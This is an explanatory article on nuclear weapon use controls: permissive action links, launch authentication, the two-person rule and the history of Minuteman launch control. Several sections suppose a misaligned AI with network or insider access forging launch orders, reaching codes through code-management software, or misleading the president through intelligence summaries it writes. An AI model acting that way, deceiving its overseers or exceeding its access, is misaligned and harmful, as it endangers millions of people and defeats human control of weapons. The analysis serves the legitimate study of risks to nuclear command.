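# Nuclear weapon safeguards against unauthorized use, and whether they would stop an AI system

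## How nuclear launch is controlled, and what an AI would have to get past

Nuclear weapon safeguards are the locks, codes, rules and guards meant to prevent anyone from using a nuclear-armed state's weapons without a valid order. Their designers wanted to stop people, such as a rogue officer, a thief, a foreign spy or an allied army with American bombs on its bases. Whether the same measures would stop an artificial intelligence with aims of its own is a newer question, and the answer depends on what the measures are and where each applies in the launch process.

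Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (2026), a yearly count by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that they held a total of about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. About 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles at high alert.

### The always/never problem

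A state that relies on nuclear deterrence wants its weapons to work whenever the head of government orders their use, and never otherwise. Pentagon insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) commits the agency that builds the warheads to guard against "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use".

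Positive control ensures that an ordered launch happens, and negative control prevents a launch that nobody ordered. (Official American usage is looser, and "positive control" in a Pentagon document often means secure possession of the weapon.) Use control, the devices and procedures that let someone use a nuclear weapon only on a valid order, has to provide both kinds of control.

Measures that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons can make authorized use less reliable, and vice versa. A lock can jam, for example, or its code can go missing. In a passage excerpted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that the American commands had been "asked to do the impossible". The permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The United States fitted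 PALs to its bombs in Europe. PALs protect warheads well in storage and transit, but *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how technicians unlock them before mounting warheads on missiles in silos and submarines. After that, protection against misuse depends on other barriers.

### From warning to detonation

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) links the president to the weapons. It consists of the sensors, networks, command posts and people that warn of attack and carry decisions to nuclear forces. In *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) say the system has over 250 components and describe it as a patchwork that grew over decades without an overall design.

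Infrared satellites detect a missile launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars follow the missile in mid-course. Staff combine these reports with intelligence and check them by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, then judges whether an attack on North America is under way. As a safeguard, assessors look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. This should keep a fault in one kind of instrument from being mistaken for an attack.

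The assessment goes to an emergency conference of the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. Missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from nearby submarines in perhaps half that. Some analysts therefore estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds and the deliberation to six minutes or less.

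No device constrains the president at this step. American policy has reserved the decision to the president since 1948, as the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* recounts, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule that decision. The secretary of defense advises if asked. Officers are bound to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. For much of the Cold War, some commanders also had predelegation, which is authority given in advance to someone below the head of government to use nuclear weapons in defined circumstances. According to Blair, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan granted it extensively, and Washington rolled it back at the end of the Cold War. The safeguards after this step test whether an order is genuine, not whether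 it is wise or whether the warning behind it was true.

The president has to authenticate the order. The duty officer in the Pentagon's command center reads out a sequence of letters, and the president gives the matching response from a laminated card called the "biscuit". This check depends on presidents keeping the card safe. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw his card away with his clothes, and the FBI later recovered it from the trash. Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his for months.

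Next the command center sends an emergency action message, the coded message that carries an American nuclear order to the forces. Blair described it as shorter than a tweet. It specifies the war plan and starting time, and it contains an unlock code and an authentication code. The message goes out over several channels at once, straight to the submarine, bomber and missile crews. Strategic Command in Nebraska and aircraft built to serve as flying command posts can also send it, in case the Pentagon is destroyed.

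Crews in the underground launch centers and on submarines open safes and compare the codes inside with the code they have received. If the two match, they take the order to be the president's. But Blair pointed out that the Pentagon's command center and its alternates hold these codes, and the president does not. A match therefore shows only that the message came from somewhere with access to the codes, and the crew has to trust that the president authorized it. As a further check, a submarine that received a launch order without any earlier rise in alert would surface to confirm it.

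Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, and critical acts need two qualified people. The Department of Defense requires each person to know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. It also screens both beforehand with a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, and keeps evaluating them afterwards.

A missile crew cannot fire on its own, because the missiles will not respond to its launch command without an unlock code that is held elsewhere. Submarine and bomber crews also depend on an outside code. Once missile crews have the code, they enter their targets and launch, which Blair and his colleagues estimate takes two to seven minutes. On submarines, two senior officers must first take the firing key from a safe, and the whole sequence takes 15 to 20 minutes.

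Even in flight, the warhead is not yet ready to explode. Switches called stronglinks keep electrical energy away from the parts that set it off, and modern requirements call for two independent ones in each firing set. One lets energy through only after receiving a unique signal of human intent, which the weapon does not store and a person must enter. The other does so when sensors detect the expected flight path, which for a ballistic missile is out through the atmosphere and back into it. A wrong signal locks the switch in the safe position. Before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. That limit covers accidents, not deliberate attempts to set off the weapon. Trajectory sensing would hinder a thief with a missile warhead on a truck, but it would not stop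 a wrongly launched missile, because that missile would follow the expected path.

These controls are tightest before the first launch. For a limited strike, the president can release a selective unlock code, which frees particular missiles for particular targets. Blair and his colleagues worried about the alternative, a universal code that frees everything. A president might well send it if he or she expected to lose contact with the forces. Crews and command posts could then launch again without further authentication from the president until the authorities replaced the codes. Replacing them often takes a full day at a missile base, and submarines at sea may have to wait days or weeks until they return to port. Blair and his colleagues concluded that no command system can offer both wartime flexibility and tight control.

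### Three routes to wrongful use

The launch chain can fail in three quite different ways, and the same safeguard may be decisive against one and irrelevant to another.

One way to use a weapon without authorization is to steal it and defeat its lock, the permissive action link (PAL). Guards, fences, the two-person rule and the PAL itself protect against this. Some American weapons also have an active protection system that senses tampering and automatically wrecks the weapon's critical components. Others have a device that lets their handlers disable them by hand. Not every weapon has every feature.

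Someone could instead leave the weapon where it is and forge the order, either by sending a false emergency action message that crews accept as real or by sending a false launch command to the missiles without going through the crews. The safeguards against this are the unlock codes, the codes in the safes and the crews themselves. Blair wrote of a "growing danger of cyber intrusion" that could counterfeit presidential commands and authentications, and he saw merit in a proposal that the secretary of defense confirm the source of any first-use order. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) now requires measures against unauthorized actions "by physical or digital means". In its announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the department acknowledged that its standards had not substantively changed since 1960.

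Both of these routes end in an unauthorized launch, meaning one without a valid order from the person entitled to give it. The remaining route ends in a mistaken launch, which the right person properly orders on the basis of false information. A person or a technical fault convinces the president that an attack is under way. The biscuit then matches, the message is authentic and the codes in the safe agree, because the order is genuine. The remaining safeguards are the cross-check between sensors and whatever doubt and time the people in the conference have. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argued that a decision needs to be rational and well informed as well as authorized, but that most of the effort had gone into carrying out whatever the president decides. Some analysts say that the option of a prompt launch makes war by false alarm possible.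 Others, the Congressional Research Service notes, think a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out Russian attack.

### Where an AI might stand

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend and would oppose. For nuclear safeguards, its intentions matter less than its position, and there are two positions to distinguish.

Network-level access means control of computers and communications, with no person or machine on site. For example, an AI might have taken over the servers that relay messages between a command center and a missile base. It could read, delay or add to those messages, but it could not open a safe.

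Insider-level access means a trusted role in the system, such as an account, a maintenance or coding task, or an advisory function that people rely on. For example, intelligence staff might use an AI assistant to condense hundreds of reports into the page that the president's advisers read. Without having broken into anything, the assistant would be writing material that people act on.

An AI with only network access would need human accomplices or machines at the site to steal a weapon. To forge an order, it would have to obtain codes that the designers kept away from people who might misuse them, though an AI with a role inside a command center might start out closer to those codes. Deceiving the president requires neither physical access nor codes, and an AI trusted to give advice would be better placed to do it than one that had broken in. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general,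 considered this last possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, though he was more concerned with error and hostile manipulation than with an AI's own aims. He warned that AI in ordinary intelligence and planning systems, well outside nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), could shape what leaders believe without their knowing that any AI was involved.

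### How much of this is public

Most of the chain above is American because the United States has published the most. Wellerstein (2019), a historian of nuclear secrecy, judged in *NC3 Decision Making* that no other nuclear power has released as much doctrine, testimony and declassified material, but still found it "somewhat hazy" which channels a president can use to convey a valid order. Official handbooks confirm the outline, in which a launch requires codes from outside, two people and a signal that a human must enter. The timings and the contents of the launch message come largely from Blair, who had inside knowledge of the system and also campaigned to change it.

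Practically all nuclear-armed states appear to leave the launch decision to a single leader, according to Wellerstein, but the safeguards below that leader differ from state to state. Some states have relied on separate custody, in which one organization holds the warheads, or the codes for them, and another holds the missiles and commands their crews. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliation system that would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker if a nuclear attack had cut off the leadership. Outsiders know most about American controls, then Soviet ones, and far less about those of the smaller arsenals. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux (2021) found analysis of why these states choose the controls they do "scarce", and the theories most directly on the subject date from just after the Cold War.

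## Permissive action links: the coded locks on American bombs in Europe

The United States developed the permissive action link (PAL) because it had put its weapons within reach of other countries' forces. It first stationed nuclear weapons in Western Europe in 1954, and by 1960 many of them were there for allied aircraft and missiles, although the Atomic Energy Act required Americans to keep possession of them until war broke out. Custodians could keep control of older bombs by storing the fissile core, a separate capsule, apart from the rest. Sealed-pit weapons had the core built in, so anyone who held one had a complete bomb. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, wrote that these weapons began to enter the stockpile in 1957. He had worked for some 30 years at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the weapons' electrical and safety parts.

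### A sentry on the runway

In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program for Congress, inspected 15 weapons sites in eight countries from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went along as scientific adviser. At one base, in Germany or Turkey, an allied plane stood ready to take off with working nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to leave, he said he would shoot the pilot. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

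Peter Stein and Peter Feaver told this story in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), though they admitted that the exact details were hazy. It also opens *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter in a security engineering textbook. The general picture has better support. Chet Holifield, the congressman who led the inspection, described it at a closed hearing in September 1962 (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Executive Session*, 1962). He said American custody at the bases was technically legal but in practice "just a token custody". He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt". One base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

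The lock came out of work on preventing accidents. According to Stevens, Sandia engineers were designing switches that would let a weapon arm only after sensing the conditions of its flight. These switches could not work for demolition charges, which soldiers carry to the target and leave there. So Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, invented a switch that closed on a coded signal from outside the weapon, as a substitute for the flight. Agnew had heard about the switch at a routine briefing in 1960, and after the European tour he saw that it could keep a bomb unusable until Americans supplied the code.

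### Kennedy's order and the objections to it

On 6 April 1961 the Kennedy White House issued a directive on securing the weapons in Europe against unauthorized use (*NSAM List*). Three high-level committees then studied the matter. Some of the studies rejected the hardware altogether, apparently on the grounds that ordinary security was enough. The armed services also objected to the name "prescribed action link" and insisted on replacing "prescribed" with "permissive", a small change that Stevens thought reflected the bitter arguments between civilian and military officials.

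Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, set out the choices in a memorandum of 29 May 1962. He listed four things a lock might be for, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping a single deranged individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
- keeping American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle
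- making the weapons useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized them

He thought existing measures already met the first aim, at least in part. The available equipment could not meet the last, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to get around the lock.

Wiesner then costed five programs. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, for about $3 million. The widest covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those for American forces and for carrier aircraft in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the widest on 6 June, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), and also ordered urgent research on better locks. (Anderson places this order after the Cuban missile crisis, but it came four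 months earlier.)

Even the committee that had pressed for locks thought this went too far. Holifield told the September hearing that the committee's members had wanted protection against saboteurs and spies on foreign soil and saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that locks were useful in some places, but he feared that a nuclear strike on a headquarters, or a communications failure, would leave American troops with weapons they could not use. He warned that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device that the government had rushed into service.

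Lemnitzer's objection was serious, and it is a plain example of the always/never problem. Wiesner answered that the code could be sent wherever a launch order could, and that any usable system of control needed that much communication anyway. If circumstances demanded, the government could also give the code to the American custodian on the spot and return to the existing arrangement. Doing so would remove most of the military risk, but it would also remove most of the lock's value just when troops were under the greatest pressure to use the weapon.

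### Slow deployment

The government first requested a lock for the Jupiter missiles, in April 1962, and Sandia's engineers had released a design by September. Sandia National Laboratories' *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* dates the retrofit to 29 September, just before the Cuban missile crisis. According to other accounts, the missiles in Turkey still had no locks during the crisis, when the Joint Chiefs, on Kennedy's orders, told the American commander there to destroy them rather than let anyone fire them without the president's explicit permission. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the lock program the government's highest priority rating.

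Batteries and chargers for the early locks proved unreliable, and Stevens wrote of extreme resentment among soldiers who felt that civilians had forced the equipment on them. Sandia sent engineers to the bases to repair it and calm people down. According to Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the generals eventually came to support the locks because they could move locked weapons close to the front without giving the Soviet army a usable bomb if it overran the position.

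The job still took far longer than Wiesner had scheduled. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey were in conflict, the defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons in the region had no locks. Fitting locks to the rest took about two more years. In 1981, almost 20 years after Kennedy's order, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap.

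### How the locks improved

Someone who wants to defeat a lock can either find the code or get around the mechanism, and designers have worked on both problems.

The stopgap combination locks blocked access to a part that the bomb needed to arm. The coded switches were inside the weapon and prevented it from arming until an operator entered the right code through a portable controller. Later versions let the crew enter the code from the cockpit. Designers also limited the number of tries, so repeated wrong guesses would disable the weapon. Other codes let authorized staff relock a weapon, change its code or practice the procedure without unlocking it.

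Preventing someone from bypassing the lock was the harder problem, because early locks were add-ons. Bellovin wrote that bypassing them was difficult but possible, and that some had false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Engineers then placed the locks deep in the weapon, where reaching them meant taking it apart. For later generations, they added a protective layer that senses intrusion and disables the weapon until it goes back to the factory. This was the self-disabling weapon that Wiesner had said did not yet exist. Stevens traced the research to the Livermore weapons laboratory and then to Sandia, which took it over in 1963 and finished development by about 1965. The designs then went unused until a military customer wanted them.

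Stevens also recorded an early test in which Sandia gave a prototype of the lock to the National Security Agency, the government's code-making and code-breaking agency. A team there spent about two weeks trying to find the code and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the inventor, was not satisfied with this result, so he kept experimenting and worked out how to find the code. In response, Sandia made such attacks a regular part of development, using its own attack team and outside contractors. Stevens concluded that knowing the technology well might matter more for an attacker than being independent of the designers.

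A well-designed lock depends on keeping the code secret, not the mechanism. Bellovin's general principle is that an attacker who takes the device apart should find nothing in it that reveals how to arm the weapon. The American government seems to have believed its own locks met this standard, since it offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, which declined.

### Locks and accident safety

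A coded lock and a safety device can look alike because both interrupt a path that must be complete before the weapon can detonate, but the lock guards against unauthorized use and the safety device against accidents. The stronglinks described earlier keep stray electricity out of the weapon's firing parts. They work with weak links, which are parts essential to detonation that designers deliberately make fragile. In a fire, the weak link should fail while the stronglink still holds, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

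These devices protect against crashes, fires and faults. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell. According to Sandia reports published by the National Security Archive (2022), it did not detonate because one switch was still in its safe position.

Accident devices offer much less protection against an intelligent attacker. The signal that opens a stronglink only has to be one that a crash would never produce by chance. Bellovin noted that the pattern is not classified, whereas a PAL code is useless once it becomes public.

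Sandia has insisted on separate hardware for safety and for locking because, Stevens explained, the two devices should open at different times. A safety device should block stray energy until as late as possible, ideally after the crew has committed to the target. A lock should open soon after a valid order, so that the force is ready. If one device did both, the pressure for readiness would weaken safety. Readiness still weakened safety on a version of the B61 bomb carried by F-4 aircraft on alert in Europe. The planes could not send the safety signal in flight, and the Air Force chose to leave that safety device out of action the whole time they were on alert. Stevens objected and took the matter to higher management, though he thought perhaps not high enough.

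### How far to trust the 1987 judgment

The strongest published claim for these locks comes from Stein and Feaver, who reported in 1987 that people believed the latest generation would stop even someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical skills of a national laboratory from detonating it without the code. Anderson treated this as the designers' goal and described the work behind it, which included attempts by competing agencies to break the devices.

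It deserves to be taken seriously because the designers assumed a very capable thief and the weapon can ruin itself. The attacker may also have few chances to learn from mistakes, since each failed attempt can ruin a weapon. Anderson added that the planners expected a hostile government to sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked.

But this belief comes from the people who built and tested the locks, and outsiders cannot check it, because the test results are secret and no independent laboratory will get a locked warhead to experiment on. In the two-week test of the early prototype, skilled code-breakers failed to defeat the lock, but a Sandia engineer then succeeded. The prototype was much cruder than later locks, so its defeat is little direct evidence about them, but it does show that a failed attack is weak evidence that a lock is secure. The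 belief also applied only to the newest designs, at a time when many weapons in Europe had older locks. And it was about preventing a nuclear explosion, so a thief might still get away with the plutonium.

The claim is plausible for theft but not certain. It also dates from 1987, when nobody was considering an AI that could contribute some of the laboratory's expertise.

### Which weapons have locks

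Anderson wrote in 2020 that PALs protect most American nuclear weapons. They matter most on aircraft bombs, including the B61s that the United States still keeps in Europe, because these bombs are kept in storage or near aircraft, and some are on allied soil.

Accounts of the controls on ballistic missiles differ somewhat, but in both of the accounts cited here, the warhead of a missile on alert does not rely on a closed PAL. Blair and colleagues reported that technicians release the locks on missile warheads before mounting them. Bellovin described a separate use control system on submarine missiles, which the Navy had added by 1997. Silo and submarine missiles made up more than 80 percent of deployed American strategic weapons when Blair and colleagues wrote, so the coded lock does not prevent a launch for most of the force that could fire within minutes.

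### An attacker with only networks

Wiesner's aims all concerned people who could physically reach a weapon, such as a disturbed soldier, an allied squadron or a raiding party. An AI with only network access could not do that. In the published designs, the code enters the weapon through a controller that someone connects, or through equipment in the aircraft, so an AI that controlled only distant computers could not detonate a bomb in a storage vault even if it had the right code. Against such an AI, most of the protection comes from the lack of a connection, and the lock adds little. If modernization ever connected the weapons to a network, that protection would be gone and the lock would matter much more.

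The lock does help if the AI tries to work through people. Suppose the AI sent a false order to the crew guarding some bombs. Even if the crew fully believed it, they could not arm the bombs unless the order also contained the correct code, however persuasive the AI was.

A coded lock protects a bomb only as long as the code stays out of reach, so it depends on the system that creates, stores and delivers the codes. In the early 1960s, Sandia engineers went to Europe to help officers set up code management there. A single code for every weapon would have been simple, but one leak would have exposed them all. Anderson described an alternative, group codes that each opened a small batch of weapons. These became more important when presidents wanted to release only some weapons, such as the nuclear artillery in one country. The system then had to turn one presidential decision into many separate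 codes, quickly and without mistakes.

Technicians have to open a weapon to replace its parts, so they need a separate code to switch off the tamper protection. A technician who can open one weapon must not be able to work out the code that opens them all. Anderson wrote that American systems now use public-key cryptography for this, in which knowing one key does not reveal its partner. In 2004, Bellovin had found no sign of it inside the locks themselves, only a prototype from the late 1980s that never entered service. If Anderson is right, some of the protection depends on ciphers, which advances in code-breaking could weaken.

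Bellovin reported that air bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form. The devices that store the codes run on software and have tamper protection similar to that of the weapons. In one case Anderson described, tests showed that fragments of a code-holding device could survive its emergency destruction, and engineers rewrote the software so that no surviving fragment would hold a complete key. Keeping the codes secret therefore depends partly on software. Software needs updates, and each update gives someone a chance to introduce a fault, by accident or on purpose.

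Blair and colleagues wrote that the National Security Agency issues new launch codes for missiles and submarines, and that the codes and associated equipment are physically carried to each base and submarine. If bomb codes move the same way, an AI that only watched the networks might never see them in transit.

An AI with insider-level access would be much better placed. It might write or check the software in the code-holding devices, help to generate the codes, or keep the records of which code belongs to which weapon. PALs were a defense against insiders from the start, but those insiders were custodians and pilots, who had the weapon but not the code. An AI in code management would have the code but not the weapon, so the lock in the bomb would not limit it. It would still need someone at the weapon, so protection would depend on the guards, the two-person rule and whatever checks the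 staff make on the software and the codes.

The locks would not prevent a mistaken launch, because the codes go out with the order. An AI that disrupted communications could also keep the codes from arriving, which is the situation Lemnitzer feared. The disruption would not cause an unauthorized launch, but a government that expected it might release its codes earlier in a crisis, and the locks would then be open before any order to fire.

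The lock's design does not determine who holds the codes. Wiesner pointed out in 1962 that any level of command could hold them, down to the custodian beside the bomb. Where the codes are kept has mattered as much as how well the lock works, as the history of the Minuteman unlock code also shows.

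## Minuteman launch control from 1960 to 1977

The coded locks in Europe were useful because the people who held the bombs did not have the codes. The United States did not separate the codes from the crews of its main land-based missile, the Minuteman, until 1977. The Air Force put the first Minutemen on alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and had 1,000 of them within a few years. Critics inside and outside the government found serious faults in how crews controlled them. Those faults are now historical, since the Air Force replaced the most disputed piece of equipment in 1977 and has since rebuilt the consoles around it.

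### Fifty missiles and five crews

Each missile sat in its own silo, several miles from an underground launch control center where two officers oversaw ten missiles. Five centers and their 50 missiles made up a squadron. Cables connected every center to every missile in the squadron, so a crew could also command missiles assigned to other centers. *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs* (Blair and Brewer, 1977) describes this arrangement using unclassified material. Blair had been a launch officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson, 2018, *Q&A*).

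A launch normally took two crews. The officers in a center compared the order with the codes in their safe, confirmed that another center had also received a valid order, and turned their keys together. The safe had two locks, and each officer knew the combination to only one. According to the 1988 Los Angeles Times report *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers*, the keyholes were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both keys at once. Each center's command counted as one vote, and once two centers had voted, the missiles could lift off in about eight seconds.

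A single crew could also launch the whole squadron, but only after a delay. Under a strict two-vote rule, a Soviet attack that destroyed the other four centers would have left 50 working missiles useless. Blair and Brewer put the delay at "a matter of hours", but Blair (2014) later wrote in *Mad Fiction* that a timer holds back a single vote for at least thirty minutes, and that this feature still existed.

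The delay gave the other crews time to cancel a launch command sent by only one crew. Their equipment automatically warned them of such a command, and they had training and orders to cancel it. Blair and Brewer thought a single rogue crew could succeed only if all four other centers failed at once, through technical faults or negligence. Crews also had to test the cancel command on every missile each day, using the real code, according to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), a companion text to a history of the missile.

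This veto worked against one crew, but if two centers voted to launch, the other three could not stop them. The system protected well against one disturbed or disloyal crew, but it relied on the assumption that two crews would never conspire.

### Rubel's memorandum and the Fletcher Committee

John Rubel, a senior official in the Pentagon's research office, objected to the design before any Minuteman was on alert. The design let crews fire only a whole squadron at a time and gave them no way to stop a launch partway, and he feared that an accident or a few people might set off a launch. He signed a memorandum to the Air Force's assistant secretary for research on 2 November 1960. By 9 December it had reached General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile development.

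The correspondence that followed was mostly about flexibility, meaning the ability to fire fewer missiles and choose among targets. The Air Force Systems Command's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) comes with a list of these papers. On 15 April 1961, nine days after the White House directive on weapons in Europe, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wrote to the secretary of the Air Force about Minuteman flexibility. He wrote again in July, this time about "flexibility and safety", and the Air Force then set up a committee to study both.

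James Fletcher, who later ran NASA, chaired the group. Its members came from Bell Laboratories, Harvard, the RAND Corporation, the California Institute of Technology, the CIA and the staff of the Joint Chiefs, among other places. They reported on 27 September 1961, after about two months.

The committee had to judge Minuteman against the Pentagon's June 1960 nuclear safety directive. The missile largely met that standard, apart from worries about fire in the silo and intruders reaching the warhead. But the committee thought the standard was inadequate because it dealt with people handling weapons and with simple mechanical failures, while in Minuteman machines had taken over much of the work. About 1,000 wires ran from each launch center into a network that carried firing commands, safety commands, status reports and maintenance checks. The committee compared a squadron to one big digital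 computer and found the ways it could fail almost impossible to analyze.

The directive's timetable did not suit such a weapon either. Most of the safety studies it required came within the last ninety days before a weapon entered service. People can learn a new procedure in ninety days, but the committee estimated that redesigning the machinery would take about three years.

The committee also distrusted the calculations of the missile's safety. Engineers had specified odds of failure as low as one in 10²⁵. The committee replied that the chance of having overlooked the worst way the system could fail was probably much higher, so "probabilities that small have very little meaning". Such calculations also tend to assume that events are independent. The committee doubted that people in similar surroundings act independently, since hijackings and attacks on police officers came in spurts.

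The odds calculated for random guessing also did not apply to an intelligent, well-prepared person with good test equipment who was looking for a code. The committee suggested that engineers with the circuit diagrams try to deduce the codes. Sandia learned the same lesson from its early bomb lock. These objections apply at least as strongly to a capable AI, which would look for the one overlooked weakness and would not fail at random.

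The Air Force required two people for almost any critical act, but the committee called this a "rule of thumb" and noted that a Minuteman crew's error could involve 50 missiles at once. It suggested requiring more than two people and installing a barrier to keep the two officers from seeing each other during a launch. It also found that one person doing maintenance in a silo could learn the launch codes and, given enough time, use them to imitate two launch centers. It recommended more escorts and equipment that would destroy the codes as soon as anyone opened it.

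The committee also considered the more drastic safeguard of stationing one or more officers in a hardened room beside every silo. Each officer would control a switch that cut power to the missile's igniter and the silo door, and would restore power only after hearing the launch order independently. No electronic fault or error in the launch center could then fire the missile. The Air Force's missile division answered that staffing every silo around the clock would double the missile's operating cost over five years. It also argued that the measure would make people careless about the other safeguards, but the committee found this unconvincing.

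The committee compromised on what it called a Launch Enable System. Each missile would stay disabled until an officer in the launch center sent it an enabling signal over a different network from the one that carried launch commands, so a fault in one network could not cause a launch by itself.

The committee acknowledged the weaknesses of this compromise. Long cables would separate the officer from the switch, and the intruder alarms at the silos were still inadequate. The enabling equipment would also be in the same room as the launch officers. Different crew members might be assigned to enabling and launching, but anyone who controlled the room would control both. The new barrier would therefore protect much better against electrical faults than against a disloyal crew, and the vulnerability to a disloyal crew lasted until 1977.

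By December 1961 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, was writing to General Schriever about how the committee's changes affected the program. The committee believed that designers could have included all its safety features two or three years earlier if the Pentagon and the president's science advisers had taken part in the early design reviews. SAC had taken part, but its wishes differed from theirs.

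The Air Force declared Minuteman's safety perfect in 1962, according to Blair (2015), who cited a history by the journalist Eric Schlosser. Yet that year's crew manual had a procedure for an alarm showing that about half of the conditions for launch had already been met, so that one more error or malfunction could start a countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent an accidental launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair wrote, the remaining option was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

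### What Blair and Brewer found

After Blair left the Air Force in 1974, he pressed it to consider whether terrorists might seize a launch center. He first wrote letters, then went through members of Congress. His article with Brewer came out in September 1977, and its main finding was about what the codes in the safe did.

Those codes let a crew check whether an order was genuine, but the crew physically needed only its keys to send a launch command. Blair and Brewer wrote that the centers had no equivalent of a PAL to stop cooperating crews from launching without the president's authority. Four officers, two in each of two centers in the same squadron, could therefore have launched anywhere from one to all 50 of its missiles.

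Without adequate precautions, crew members might also have done damage beyond their own squadron. They might have sent out an attack order in the proper form, and honest crews throughout SAC, following their procedures correctly, might have taken it for a real one. The senders might also have canceled the president's codes with another message, which would have paralyzed the force. As few as two people, one in each of two centers, could have done either.

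Thousands of visitors without security clearance also entered working launch centers every year. They only had to give a name and social security number, which the Air Force usually did not check. The size of the room, which held about eight people, was the main limit on groups. Blair and Brewer compared the launch crews to airline crews before airport screening, who could not be expected to fight off hijackers by themselves. Armed help for the launch crews would have taken hours to organize.

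Blair and Brewer recommended a PAL-type lock for Minuteman above all their other proposals. Someone at a high level of command would hold the unlocking codes and send them out with the president's order, so neither a rogue crew nor someone forging an order could launch without them. Like Lemnitzer in 1962, they saw that a Soviet strike on the holders of the codes might disable the American response. They wanted the codes held as high up as possible without making the command system that fragile.

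The article is limited as evidence because it describes conditions in "the very recent past" and warns readers not to draw conclusions about the system as it stood at publication. It shows that certain people could have launched missiles, but reports no case in which anyone had tried. Vetting made it unlikely that four officers would conspire to launch, but the equipment would not have stopped them.

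Officials had offered the public much stronger reassurance. In 1961 the Defense Department had called the chance of an American nuclear weapon exploding "so remote as to be negligible", and an outside study in 1967 had found only a very slim possibility that a mishap or a deranged airman could start a nuclear exchange. The Air Force repeatedly told Blair and Brewer that it had taken "appropriate actions", but it would not describe these because the information was sensitive, so they could not check whether the actions were adequate.

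### The dispute over eight zeros

In January 2004 Blair asked McNamara what he had believed in the 1960s about locks on the Minuteman force. McNamara said he had personally made sure the missiles had them. Blair told him that the locks had been installed but that everyone knew the combination. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that SAC had quietly set the locks to all zeros. He thought SAC worried less about an unauthorized launch than about the locks interfering with a valid order. When he was a launch officer, the checklist told crews to make sure nobody had accidentally dialed a digit other than zero into the panel.

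The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force whether it was true. The Air Force replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The history blog Commonplace Facts (2020) reports that the reply also said a crew must first unlock the missile and, in a separate process, two centers must then command it to launch, using codes that the centers do not store.

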